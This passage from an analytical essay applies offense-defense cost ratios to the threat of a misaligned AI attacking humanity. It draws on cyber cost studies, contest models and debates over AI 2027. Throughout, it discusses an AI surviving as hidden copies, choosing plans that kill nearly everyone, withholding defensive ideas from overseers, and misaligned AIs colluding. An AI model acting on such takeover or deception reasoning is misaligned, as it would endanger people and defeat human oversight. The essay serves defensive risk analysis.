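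Slayton also argues that the costs depend mainly on how well each side manages complex technology and how complex its goals are. If attackers and defenders search the same system for randomly scattered flaws, a larger system makes it more likely that an attacker finds a flaw before the defenders fix it. Yet defenders have full access to their own systems, and a well-run organization can check software for common errors before releasing it, keep scanning for flaws, and install updates. Slayton attributes most failures of cyber defense so far to poor management. Skilled labor made up most of the cost on both sides of Stuxnet.

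This approach includes skill in the ratio, although Glaser and Kaufmann wanted to leave it out. Including it seems right for estimating the cost of an attack by a particular AI. It also means the AI might not have to outdo the best human defenders, since many organizations are much worse at defense.

### Retaliation, losses and territory

A state that attacks a nuclear power may lose its own cities even if its army wins. The price of its forces doesn't include this risk. Suppose a defender has spent 100, an attack requires forces costing 300, and the defender would retaliate by doing 5,000 worth of damage. The cost ratio is 3 if we count only the forces and 53 if we count everything the attacker loses. An AI with no cities or citizens might face a ratio close to 3.

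An AI attacker would still be vulnerable to retaliation as long as it depended on people for electricity and chips, because a war that ruined the human economy could ruin the AI too. Humans can deter an AI only by threatening something that it needs and that they can reach.

An attacker made of copies can also accept losses that no army could. If an AI runs at 1,000 sites and people destroy 999 of them, the last copy can rebuild, and if the number of copies doubles every month, there will be about 1,000 again in ten months. If people destroy that last copy as well, the AI is gone. Such an AI could plan its attack with almost no limit on losses, as long as it also spent resources hiding or protecting enough copies that one would survive.

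"Taking territory" changes more. Y is the price of the cheapest plan the attacker is willing to use, and a conqueror who wants cities and taxpayers won't use a plan that destroys them. Suppose again that humanity has spent 100 on defense, and that there are three ways to defeat it:

| Plan | Cost | Who could use it | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupy the world and govern it | 1,200 | A human conqueror | 12 |
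| Ruin most cities but keep power stations and chip factories staffed | 500 | An AI that still needs human workers | 5 |
| Kill nearly everyone | 150 | An AI whose machines can do all the work | 1.5 |

The weapons and defenses are the same in every row. The ratio falls because an attacker that depends less on people can use plans that would defeat a more dependent attacker's own purpose, and having more plans to choose from cannot raise the cost of the cheapest one. An AI could therefore become more dangerous by needing people less, even if it became no richer or more skilled.

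Some aims would make an attack more expensive. If the AI had to build machines to replace human workers for the sake of the attack, the cost of those machines would count toward Y. An AI that cared somewhat about people, perhaps because its developers had partly succeeded in teaching it to, might refuse the cheapest plans.

### What AI-run attack and defense cost now

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyberspace favors attackers, nine that it favors defenders, and 48 other claims about cyber conflict, then examines how progress in AI would affect each. Some effects help offense and others help defense, and Lohn concludes that there is no single answer. Lohn says the balance can be expressed in money but also in other terms, including the damage attacks do, the influence they give an aggressor, and the inconvenience of defending,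 such as having to remember thirty passwords. Lohn adds that cost estimates for offensive operations vary by six orders of magnitude, the difference between $1,000 and $1 billion.

*Deception and Detection* (Maschmeyer, 2026) argues that, overall, AI automation helps defense more than offense, because offense requires creative deception, which AI models struggle with, while defense requires pattern recognition, which they excel at. Even if this is true of current models, it would not apply to a superintelligence, which would presumably be better at deception than any human.

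Recent studies have begun to estimate what this work costs, though mostly for either the attacker or the defender alone. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) examine figures that Anthropic published about its models. A thousand runs of one model, Mythos Preview, cost under $20,000 and found several dozen apparent software flaws. The run that found the most publicized flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the larger sum is a better measure of the cost. In another experiment, several hundred attempts to attack the Firefox browser cost about $4,000 and produced two crude working attacks, or about $2,000 each.

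The $2,000 is purely an attacker cost. It is also the cost of attacking an easy target, because the researchers had removed some security features and Firefox's normal defenses would have stopped both attacks. In 2024 a broker was reportedly offering $5 million to $7 million for previously unknown ways to break into an iPhone. The cost of finding flaws could fall on either side, because defenders can run the same search. Defenders then have to check the results and fix the real flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports of possible flaws in Firefox, of which only 22 were genuine vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues calculate, using assumed hours and wages, that checking 112 reports would cost between $5,600 and $56,000.

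*BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on AI agents that defend networks, gives only the defender's costs. An eight-minute attack generates records of about 112 million tokens, the word fragments AI companies charge for. Having Claude Opus 4.7 read them all would cost $560, or $37 million for a year of continuous monitoring. Sending it a short summary every minute would cost about $2,000 a year. If the summaries work equally well, a defender who pays for the full records has a cost ratio 18,000 times lower than one who uses summaries, even though both are equally hard to attack, so X is a useful measure of defense only if the defender spends sensibly.

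*Make the Adversary Spend More* (2026) proposes judging decoy servers by the true ratio of the attacker's wasted effort to the defender's spending, which is close to a marginal cost ratio. So far the project has measured only the defender's spending, which better design cut by about 63 percent per session. That would raise the ratio to about 2.7 times its previous value if attackers wasted as much effort as before.

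*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research comparing the costs of attack and defense when attackers hide new flaws in the fixes they offer to software projects. Attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending, and automated defenses detected only about 62 percent of the attacks. But if the cost of defense includes reviewing honest contributions, which projects have to do anyway, the ratio exaggerates the attackers' advantage.

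In *CyberChainBench*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) come closest to a like-for-like comparison. They had the same AI agents attack and repair smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The agents worked on copies of the blockchain from just before real thefts. The researchers scored each attack by how much of the original thief's profit it captured, and required each repair to stop the theft without blocking legitimate transactions.

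| Model | Cost per attack attempt | Share of profit captured | Cost per repair attempt | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.39 | 43.7% | $2.31 | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $4.45 | 42.3% | $4.92 | 21.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | $3.27 | 43.3% | $5.13 | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.92 | 20.2% | $21.86 | 1.1% |

For GPT-5.5, an attempt at attack costs about the same as an attempt at repair. Dividing each cost by its success rate gives $5.47 per successful attack and $9.87 per successful repair, a ratio of 0.55. Unlike attackers, defenders have to keep the system working. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped the theft in 99 percent of cases, but almost always blocked legitimate transactions too.

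These figures compare the prices of two tasks, which is not the same as a cost ratio. The agents already knew each flaw's location and type, so the prices leave out most of the search. The attacks covered 200 cases and the repairs only 94, partly because most of the contracts in the collection cannot be changed once they are on the blockchain. The figures also exclude what the contracts' owners had already spent on security. The result is still clear by Slayton's definition, because GPT-5.5's 200 attacks cost less than $500 in total and would have taken $57.4 million.

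An earlier study of ordinary software, *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite pattern. Coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic repaired about 90 percent of known flaws but exploited only 32.5 to 57.5 percent. The study's dollar figures are rewards that companies had paid for reports of the flaws, so they measure value rather than cost.

All of these prices are falling fast. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests falls 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. These figures are prices for something both sides use, not attack costs or cost ratios. If attackers and defenders rent the same models at the same time, their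 costs fall together and the ratio stays the same.

The defender often buys before the attacker does. Suppose it pays $100 for 100 units of AI work on its security, and an attacker needs 300 units to get through. A year later, prices have fallen 13-fold, so those 300 units cost about $23. The cost ratio is 0.23 if we divide by the $100 the defender paid, but still 3 if we divide by the $7.70 that the same defenses would cost now. The second figure better measures how strong the defenses are for what they would cost today. But an attacker with $50 can now afford the attack, which was out of reach a year earlier.

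## When no finite ratio exists

In almost every example so far, an attacker could succeed by spending enough. But some defenses would stop an attacker with any budget. Other defenses can be beaten by a sufficiently clever attacker for the same small cost, however much the defender spends. Which case applies depends on the contest success function, the formula that gives an attack's expected result from what each side has invested.

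### Two standard formulas

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compares two families of formulas. In the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced, an attacker that invests A against a defender that invests D has

chance of success = A^m / (A^m + D^m).

The number m measures how much investing more than the other side improves the chance of winning. If m is 1, an attacker must invest nine times as much as the defender to have a 90 percent chance of success. If m is 2, the attacker must invest three times as much. These ratios are the same whether the defender has invested $100 or $100 billion. As m rises, the required ratio falls toward 1, and in the limit the side that invests more always wins.

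In the difference form, success depends on how many more units one side has than the other:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(k(D − A))).

Here k plays the same role as m in the ratio form. If k is 0.04, a value Hirshleifer uses in examples, an attacker always needs about 55 more units than the defender has for a 90 percent chance of success. That margin is many times the size of a small defense, but it shrinks to a tiny fraction as the defense grows.

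| Defender's investment | Ratio for a 90% chance: ratio form, m = 1 | Ratio form, m = 2 | Difference form, k = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 9 | 3 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 3 | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 3 | 1.005 |

As on the island, the total ratio in the last column falls even though the attacker must still add one unit for each unit of defense.

Hirshleifer expects the ratio form to fit a uniform battlefield, with full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness. The difference form fits better when the losing side has refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. It gives a side that invests nothing some chance of success, while the ratio form gives that side none if the opponent invests anything. A superhuman AI would presumably not get tired, but it might still have to search for people in hiding, so neither form obviously fits.

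In the ratio form with m at 1, an attacker that invests a thousand times as much as the defender succeeds 99.90 percent of the time. If the defender doubles its investment, the attacker's chance falls to 99.80 percent. Between equal opponents, the same doubling would cut it from 50 to 33 percent. With m at 2 and the thousandfold advantage, the doubling lowers the attacker's chance only from 99.9999 to 99.9996 percent.

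These figures assume that a unit of defense and a unit of attack are equally effective. Hirshleifer notes that each side's investment can have its own effectiveness coefficient. If better defenses made each unit of defense a thousand times as effective, the attacker's chance would drop from 99.90 percent to 50 percent.

In the difference form, a thousand-to-one ratio doesn't determine the attacker's chance of success. An attacker with 10 units against 0.01 succeeds about 60 percent of the time, one with 100 against 0.1 succeeds 98 percent of the time, and one with 1,000 against 1 is practically certain to succeed.

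Neither formula gives the attacker a 100 percent chance of success when both sides have invested something, so no finite cost ratio guarantees success against even a single unit of defense. A target of 99.9 percent avoids this problem and requires a ratio of 999 in the ratio form with m = 1.

### Ten software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a contest in which lowering the required odds doesn't always help. An attacker is looking for "zero days", flaws in a piece of software that its developers and users don't know about. The software has N flaws. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average, the two sides search independently, and nobody adds new flaws in the meantime. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has not found it too. The expected number of useful flaws is then

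E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed the number that exist. The rest is the share of flaws the defender has missed.

Suppose there are ten flaws, and the attacker wants enough effort to expect one useful flaw.

| Defender's effort | Least attacker effort | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
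| 5 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.11 |
| more than 9 | no amount is enough | none |

The cost ratio falls until the defender has found half of the flaws and then rises. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. The attacker's effort still rises in every row, but slowly at first. Going from 1 unit of defense to 2 adds only 0.14 to it, while going from 8 to 9 adds 5.

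When the defender spends more than 9 units of effort, it leaves less than one flaw on average. Even an attacker that finds all ten flaws then can't expect one it can use, and a thousand units of effort would be no better than ten because there is nothing else to find. An attacker that needs only half a usable flaw on average, which might mean an even chance of having one, could still get that against a defender that has spent 9.5 units. Once the defender has spent 10, no flaws are left. The defender has then reached saturation, meaning it has covered every attack route as fully as possible.

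Both sides may also improve together, for instance when everyone gets a better search tool. The attacker expects 1.6 useful flaws if each side spends 2 units, 2.5 if each spends 5, 1.6 again if each spends 8, and none if each spends 10. Garfinkel and Dafoe infer that automated search could help attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run. They add that automated tools might tend to find the same flaws, which would favor defenders from the start.

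How close real software is to saturation depends on how many flaws it has. The security researcher Eric Rescorla has argued that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so defensive searches achieve little. The formula implies the same when flaws are plentiful. With 10,000 flaws, a defender who finds 100 raises the attacker's effort from 1 unit to only 1.01. Programmers also add new flaws as they change their code, so to reach saturation and stay there, a defender has to find flaws faster than they appear.

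### Conditions for saturation

A similar limit appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion. Suppose a border has ten places where an invader might cross, breaking through takes more than twice the defender's local force, and only one unit of troops can fight effectively in any one place. A defender with 5 units can put half a unit at each crossing. The invader would then need more than one unit fighting effectively at the same crossing, so even an invader with a million units could not break through.

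A defender with fewer troops has no such protection, because an invader can concentrate where the line is thin. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall, which is much more than twice as useful when it covers the whole border as when it covers half. France's fortifications in 1940 did not extend along the border with Belgium, partly because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that the war might have gone better for France if both sides had spent twice as much. A much more detailed invasion model, with several dozen parameters, also predicts that as the forces on both sides grow, the attacker benefits first and then the defender.

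Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee this pattern, though it could also arise without them:

- Local defense superiority: if the defender covers an attack route as fully as possible, attacks along it almost always fail.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can cover every route that fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have much better coverage than the defender of at least one route.
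- Aggregative success: the whole attack fails if it fails on every route, and achieves something if it succeeds on any.

Attackers do well at first because of gap exploitation. The claim that there is no finite ratio at high levels of defense depends on local defense superiority, saturation and aggregative success.

A defense that almost always works still has a serious weakness against a rich attacker, which can keep trying. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model has only one round, and they say they have not explored repeated attacks in depth. If an attack on a fully defended route has a one in a thousand chance of working, and attempts are independent, an attacker that can afford 5,000 attempts has about a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The cost ratio is then finite, though perhaps large, and an attacker with vast resources could afford the attack. But attempts may not be independent,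 since a defender can learn from the first few hundred.

Missile defense shows what happens when saturation is out of reach. In a model that Garfinkel and Dafoe take from a textbook on combat modeling, an attacker fires A missiles at a warship and the ship fires D interceptors, divided evenly among them. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

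E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

If both sides double their missiles, D/A stays the same and the number of hits doubles. Suppose every surviving missile hits the ship and each interceptor works half the time. The attacker then needs the following to expect one hit:

| Interceptors | Missiles needed | Missiles per interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 24 | 8 | 0.33 |
| 64 | 16 | 0.25 |
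| 10,240 | 1,024 | 0.1 |

More interceptors always force the attacker to fire more missiles, but they never make the ship safe from every attacker, and the ratio keeps shifting in the attacker's favor. The formula would stop applying if the ship could surround itself with a gapless wall of interceptors. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, even with an unlimited supply, because so many interceptors would get in each other's way and destroy one another. They think swarms of defensive drones could more plausibly form such a wall, because drones could hover in one place, coordinate closely, and each stop several attackers in turn.

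An attacker with overwhelming resources can therefore count on winning against a ship defended by interceptors, but not against a fully manned border or a program with no flaws left.

### Flaws that only the attacker can find

Saturation looks less secure when the attacker is more skilled than the defender as well as richer. In the ten-flaw model, both sides could eventually find every flaw. Suppose instead that the program has twelve flaws. Either side can find ten of them, but the other two are so subtle that only a superhuman attacker can recognize them. This example is invented and does not come from Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis. The attacker searches for all twelve at random, so with 6 units of effort it finds half of them, including on average one that the defender cannot find.

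| Defender's effort | Least attacker effort, no hidden flaws | Cost ratio | Least attacker effort, two hidden flaws | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 1.7 | 0.34 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.11 | 4 | 0.44 |
| 10 | no amount is enough | none | 6 | 0.60 |
| 100 | no amount is enough | none | 6 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | no amount is enough | none | 6 | 0.0006 |

The defender becomes invulnerable after spending 10 units if it has no hidden flaws. If two flaws are hidden from it, an attack costs 6 units from that point on, and more defensive spending does not help, just as it did not help against the unknown fourth way into the laboratory. An attacker that could tell which two flaws the defender was unable to see might need fewer than 6 units, since it could go straight to them.

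A defender that finds ten flaws, fixes them, keeps searching and finds nothing more can't tell whether it has found every flaw or only those it is able to find. A stronger AI can sometimes find new flaws in a program that seemed clean after earlier searches, which shows that the earlier confidence was misplaced. If it finds none, an even stronger AI might still find some.

Greater skill could also undermine the other conditions. Local defense superiority fails if the attacker finds a way around the repair or persuades a guard to open a well-guarded door. In the invasion model, it fails if the attacker's machines can fight packed more tightly than human troops. If three attacking units fit in the space of one defending unit, and even a defender at full density can stop only two, one gets through at every crossing. Aggregative success fails if the attacker can combine leaks that are harmless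 on their own, such as a slight delay in a program's response and an error message that reveals too much.

Defenders can sometimes close a route without knowing about it. Unplugging a computer from the network blocks every remote attack on that computer, including the ones nobody has thought of. A mathematical proof that a program always does what its specification requires rules out whole classes of flaws, though the proof offers no protection if the specification is wrong or the attacker bribes someone in the building. Even so, these methods are much better than searching for individual flaws when the attacker's skill is unknown, because they don't require the defender to be as clever as the attacker.

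### Cheap intelligence and a finite list

The AI researcher Richard Socher is more optimistic. *AI Safety Paradox*, an essay on his website, argues that superintelligence will help defenders in cyberwarfare and biological warfare. Socher argues that the number of attack routes is large but finite, in reply to the usual worry that an attacker has to find only one route while the defender has to cover them all. If covering one route costs c and the defender has a budget of B, it can cover B/c routes. Since c is mostly the cost of intelligence, which is falling, Socher expects B/c to eventually exceed the number of routes. An AI would then find and fix every flaw in a computer network. It would also work out every pathogen that could infect people and prepare vaccines or treatments in advance.

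Socher puts the number of viable virus variations at about 40,000, citing an analysis by an AI agent. Suppose defenders have $1 billion and covering each variation costs $10 million. They can then cover only 100 of the 40,000. If the cost falls to $25,000, they can cover all of them, and the attacker's budget no longer matters, as in the ten-flaw model at 10 units.

Defenders might still be vulnerable in the meantime. If finding and exploiting a route also costs $10 million at the start, an attacker with $10 million can already afford one while nearly all the routes are open. The cost has to fall 400-fold before the defenders finish, which would take about 2.3 years if it fell 13-fold a year, like the price of a given level of AI performance. Socher's argument therefore favors defense in the long run but is compatible with a dangerous period first, much as Garfinkel and Dafoe predict for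 automated search.

Defense also has costs besides intelligence, such as the trials and factories a vaccine needs. If those add $100,000 per route, $1 billion can cover at most 10,000 routes, even if intelligence is free. An attacker may have physical costs too, but only for one pathogen instead of 40,000.

A finite set of attacks can still be too large to check. There are about 10^143 ways to fill a hundred-character message with letters and spaces, and some of them might persuade a particular employee to reveal a password. No defender could prepare for each message separately. A defender could shorten the list by treating "persuading an employee" as a single route and requiring two people to approve anything important. But fully covering that route would mean stopping every possible message, including one written by an AI that is extraordinarily good at persuasion. Grouping attacks therefore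 makes saturation easier to reach in theory, but it also makes local defense superiority less plausible. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks based on deceiving people for future work.

Socher says the argument would fail if there were infinitely many attack routes, or if attackers could cut their costs massively while defenders could not. A misaligned superintelligence facing people with weaker AI would meet the second condition almost by definition. Socher considers stories in which an AI designs a virus that spreads undetected and then kills everyone at once, and answers that anyone with such a powerful AI would have used it to make an equally powerful vaccine. That reply is reasonable if the AI works for the defenders, or if they have another one as good, but it doesn't address the case in which the most capable AI is itself the attacker. The two-hidden-flaws example describes that case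 with a finite and quite short list of attack routes.

### Many battlefields

Garfinkel and Dafoe's border can be saturated because only so many troops fit in one place. Without such a limit, larger numbers can be decisive. In 1921, Émile Borel introduced a model of this kind, now known as the Colonel Blotto game. Two sides divide their resources among n battlefields without seeing each other's choices, and whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010) surveys such games.

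In a contest over n battlefields, a side with n times the other's resources wins all of them. Suppose there are ten battlefields and the defender has 10 units. An attacker with 100 units can put 10 on each battlefield. The defender can match that on only one, by abandoning the rest, and the stronger side wins ties in the model. The attacker therefore wins all ten however the defender deploys, and the cost ratio for this guaranteed clean sweep is 10 at every scale.

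With a smaller advantage the attacker still wins most battlefields, but not all:

| Attacker's advantage | Battlefields won on average, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 5 |
| 2 to 1 | 7.5 |
| 5 to 1 | 9 |
| 8 to 1 | 9.6 |
| 10 to 1 or more | 10 |

The 8-to-1 figure follows from a result in *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2008), which studies a version of the game where unspent resources keep their value. The figure holds if the battlefields are worth enough for both sides to spend everything. At 2 to 1, the weaker side's best strategy is to leave each battlefield empty half the time and surprise the stronger side elsewhere. Kovenock and Roberson compare this to guerrilla warfare.

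The result that the attacker wins every battlefield depends on the rule that the larger force always wins. If each battlefield follows the ratio form with m = 1, both sides do best by spreading their forces evenly over battlefields of equal value. An attacker with a 10-to-1 advantage then wins each battlefield with probability 10/11, and wins all ten only 39 percent of the time.

An attacker may need to win at only one point. A power grid, for example, can fail if one critical part does, so the defender must win at every point. The economists Derek Clark and Kai Konrad analyzed this contest in 2007, using the ratio form at each point. By their theorem, which Kovenock and Roberson restate, both sides spread their spending evenly over the n points if holding the network is worth at least n − 1 times as much to the defender as breaking it is to the attacker. The ratio of the defender's spending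 to the attacker's then equals the ratio of those two values.

Suppose there are ten points, and the network is worth 1,900 to the defender while breaking it is worth 100 to the attacker. The defender spends about 569 in total and the attacker about 30. At each point the defender's chance of holding is 19/20, or 95 percent, which sounds safe. But the chance of holding all ten is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

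The attacker gets a 40 percent chance of success for a nineteenth of the defender's spending, a cost ratio of about 0.05. The defender could improve its odds by spending more, but the improvement would be worth less than the extra spending. Under a rule that the larger force always wins, rather than the ratio form, the attacker does better to strike at most one point, chosen at random, while the defender still has to cover them all.

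The positions are reversed when the attacker has to win everywhere. An AI trying to eliminate every group of human survivors would face this problem, and so would people trying to delete every copy of an AI. Suppose an AI has a thousand times humanity's resources, and humanity has divided its own evenly among a thousand refuges. Under Borel's rule, the AI takes all thousand. Under the ratio form with m = 1, if the AI also spreads its forces evenly, it has a 1,000/1,001 chance of taking each refuge but only a 37 percent chance of taking them all.

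The more favorable figure is somewhat suspect. With ten thousand refuges and the same total resources, the formula would cut the AI's chance to less than one in twenty thousand, because it gives every refuge a small chance of holding out, however little the refuge contains. But real refuges need some minimum of food, people and concealment. Dividing resources below that minimum would make each refuge easier to destroy without adding another independent chance of survival.

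## Whether spending on defense still matters against a far stronger attacker

Whether better defenses are worth paying for depends on how far ahead the attacker is and whether the defenders will have strong AI of their own. Nobody knows how far ahead a future AI would be. Some people find it encouraging that defense has kept up with very large changes in technology before.

### Past wars and past hacking

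In 2023 the writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that the offense-defense balance rarely changes much, even when technology does. The share of people who die in war has fluctuated since 1400 but shows almost no long-run trend, although armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the internet. Tabarrok tentatively suggests that this is because every attacker also has to defend. An invader must hold what it conquers and a hacker needs secure computers, so attackers also want protection against any technology that makes attack easier. If AI fits this pattern, defense spending should remain roughly as effective as it is today.

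O'Keefe (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, agrees that this matters a great deal for how much to fear misaligned AI, but doubts that war deaths measure the balance, because the death rate is a worldwide total and the balance is specific to each pair of opponents. It is also unclear whether a shift toward offense should raise or lower deaths. Easy conquest should make wars more common, but strong defenses make them longer, as in the First World War, and long wars can kill more people.

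O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, and O'Keefe is 99 percent confident that the four strongest groups of 100,000 years ago held much less than 1 percent. This measure is also flawed, because large states may have absorbed small ones by becoming richer and better organized, even if attack got no cheaper compared with defense.

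A more serious objection is that a conqueror needs only a temporary advantage. If a new weapon makes attack easy for ten years and everyone then learns to stop it, the average over a century may hardly change, but that doesn't help a society destroyed in the third year. O'Keefe points out that history has many such societies.

Tabarrok's explanation may also fail when the attacker is an AI. States look for defenses against their own weapons because they expect rivals to copy those weapons. An AI that no longer needed human workers could make the air unbreathable with little danger to itself, so it would have no reason to invent a defense. It might also keep its weapons secret, use science that people can't follow, or win before anyone had time to copy them. This argument is convincing for poisons and diseases but less so for hacking tools, since an AI runs on computers and would have to protect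 itself from any tool that people captured.

O'Keefe adds that the worst wars have become deadlier. Before 1600 no conflict killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people in the world, and since then several have. A reader replied that wars may simply have grown to involve more of the planet. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the country's population but barely affected the world total. O'Keefe accepted the point, which weakens the case that weapons became more destructive for the countries fighting.

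Another commenter, Dagon, thought that wars between humans could teach us little here, because the winner usually wants a habitable place afterward and an AI might not. Weapons that could ruin the planet for civilization already exist, and the defense so far has been to persuade people not to use them. Dagon suggested looking at what humans have done to rainforests, buffalo and rats. O'Keefe agreed that an AI with no use for a habitable Earth changes the calculation dramatically, but answered that people worried about an AI using nuclear weapons still need to know whether they can stop it from seizing control of them. O'Keefe seems right. An attacker that doesn't mind ruining the planet has easier plans to choose from, but protecting the missiles still makes one of those plans harder.

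Tabarrok's evidence from hacking predates AI models that can find and exploit software flaws on their own. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes an exponential rise in newly disclosed flaws and a wave of serious ones in October 2026 that people called "Black October". A few weeks earlier, Lambert had predicted that powerful hacking models that anyone can download would speed up existing trouble rather than cause disaster, and still largely believes this, but with less confidence. The harm had so far fallen mainly on companies running large digital products, and security teams were strained but still making fixes.

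That is roughly what Tabarrok would expect. But attackers and defenders have both had access to capable models, so this experience is weak evidence about a conflict in which the attacker has the best AI and the defenders have nothing close to it.

### Defenders with their own AI

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the arrival of superhuman AI. In the worse of its two endings, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and then, in 2030, releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons. The weapons infect almost everyone before a chemical spray triggers them, and drones kill the survivors.

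Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers in this story while everyone else's defenses hardly improve, even though doctors can cure cancer and aging by 2029. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks much simpler technology could spoil the attack. Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing by a factor of 3, and a crude boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together that is

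4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

If each patient would otherwise have infected 15 others, each would now infect fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out. This assumes that nearly everyone has the equipment and that the attacker doesn't design a disease to get around it. But inventing a filter doesn't require a superintelligence, and Buterin argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and lamps.

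Buterin admits that a war like this would still be extremely dangerous, but argues that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already has a powerful position. Suppose the AI values complete control at 100, its present position at 70, and the result of a failed attack at 0. It gains from attacking only if its chance of success is above 70 percent, so defenses that cut the chance from 90 to 60 percent would deter it. If its present position were worth only 10, it would still attack at 60 percent. Partial defenses therefore work best as a deterrent against an AI that has a lot to lose. They may also persuade it to wait until it is stronger, which helps only if people use the extra time.

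Buterin names three conditions for defenses of this kind to work. Local authorities must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. The AI must also be unable to disable everyone's defenses at once by hacking, or to control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves. Much like Garfinkel and Dafoe, Buterin expects hackers to do well while only they have a superintelligent tool for finding flaws, and defenders to win once developers have equally good tools. To counter persuasion, Buterin proposes giving people, or at least the most important decision-makers, a slightly weaker AI that is loyal to them and can warn them about manipulation.

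Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a rival company with trustworthy AI could prepare for any particular plan, including one that used biological weapons. But he doubts that such a company would exist, because by then the leading companies would probably have merged with their competitors or driven them out of business. The defensive technology would therefore come from the same misaligned AIs that people needed protection from, and those AIs could leave out the defenses that would stop them or build poor versions. In our terms, humanity would then be paying for defense without raising the cost of an attack, or at least of the attack the AIs planned.

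Tom Davidson, another participant in the discussion, thought people might notice. They could ask an AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had a great idea the AI missed, people would have reason to suspect it and could train it not to hold back. Kokotajlo replied that experts rarely agree on what an honest developer would be doing. OpenAI, for example, probably isn't pursuing any of the ten measures outside experts would most recommend to prevent a concentration of power, and this hasn't convinced people that the company is evil.

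Davidson's test seems worth running because it costs little, but it can reveal only that an AI has withheld an idea some human also had. An AI would pass if it freely suggested air filters but kept quiet about a weakness only it could see.

Having many AI companies wouldn't necessarily solve this. A commenter in the same thread pointed out that even thousands of them would use similar training methods and data, so their systems might all be misaligned in similar ways. Lukas Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide what they took. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't make a deal with humans instead and expose the rest. Humans can offer contracts that courts will enforce, while an AI planning to break the law and deceive people gives its partners little reason to trust it. Finnveden favored offering such deals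 but doubted that people would promise enough, or that they could tell which AI was telling the truth once all of them were much smarter than humans.

Even a trustworthy defensive AI would normally have to obey the law and get the owner's permission before entering a computer, whereas a misaligned AI could break in. But the defensive AI could openly use public money, official information and the help of the police and army. How much these advantages would help depends on whether governments believe there is a threat.

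Kokotajlo also points out that a country can survive the first attack and still lose the war. France could have a power grid and computer networks that no superintelligence can hack, yet be defeated by an army of robots and drones made in the United States and China. Such defenses might prevent the AI from winning quickly and cleanly but not from winning a long, destructive war, so their value depends on what the AI is trying to do and how long it can keep fighting.

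### How much a lead of a few months is worth

Even if defenders have a trustworthy AI, it may be behind the attacker's. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large to overcome, because the stronger AI might find a plan the weaker one had missed, or sabotage the weaker one's countermeasures. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by more than that.

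Davidson answers that six months seems fine, because building the machinery for a takeover and carrying it out would both take years. Suppose an attacker needs 36 months to build enough robots and factories. Defenders who start 6 months later and need 24 months to prepare finish at month 30, with 6 months to spare. If the attacker can win in 12 months with existing laboratories and hijacked computers, the same defenders finish 18 months too late. Davidson and Kokotajlo therefore disagree partly about how much an AI would have to build before attacking.

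The importance of a lead also depends on how fast AI is improving. If an AI's effective resources, including any gains in skill, grow at a steady rate, a lead in months corresponds to the following advantage in resources:

| Time for effective resources to double | Advantage from a 3-month lead | Advantage from a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
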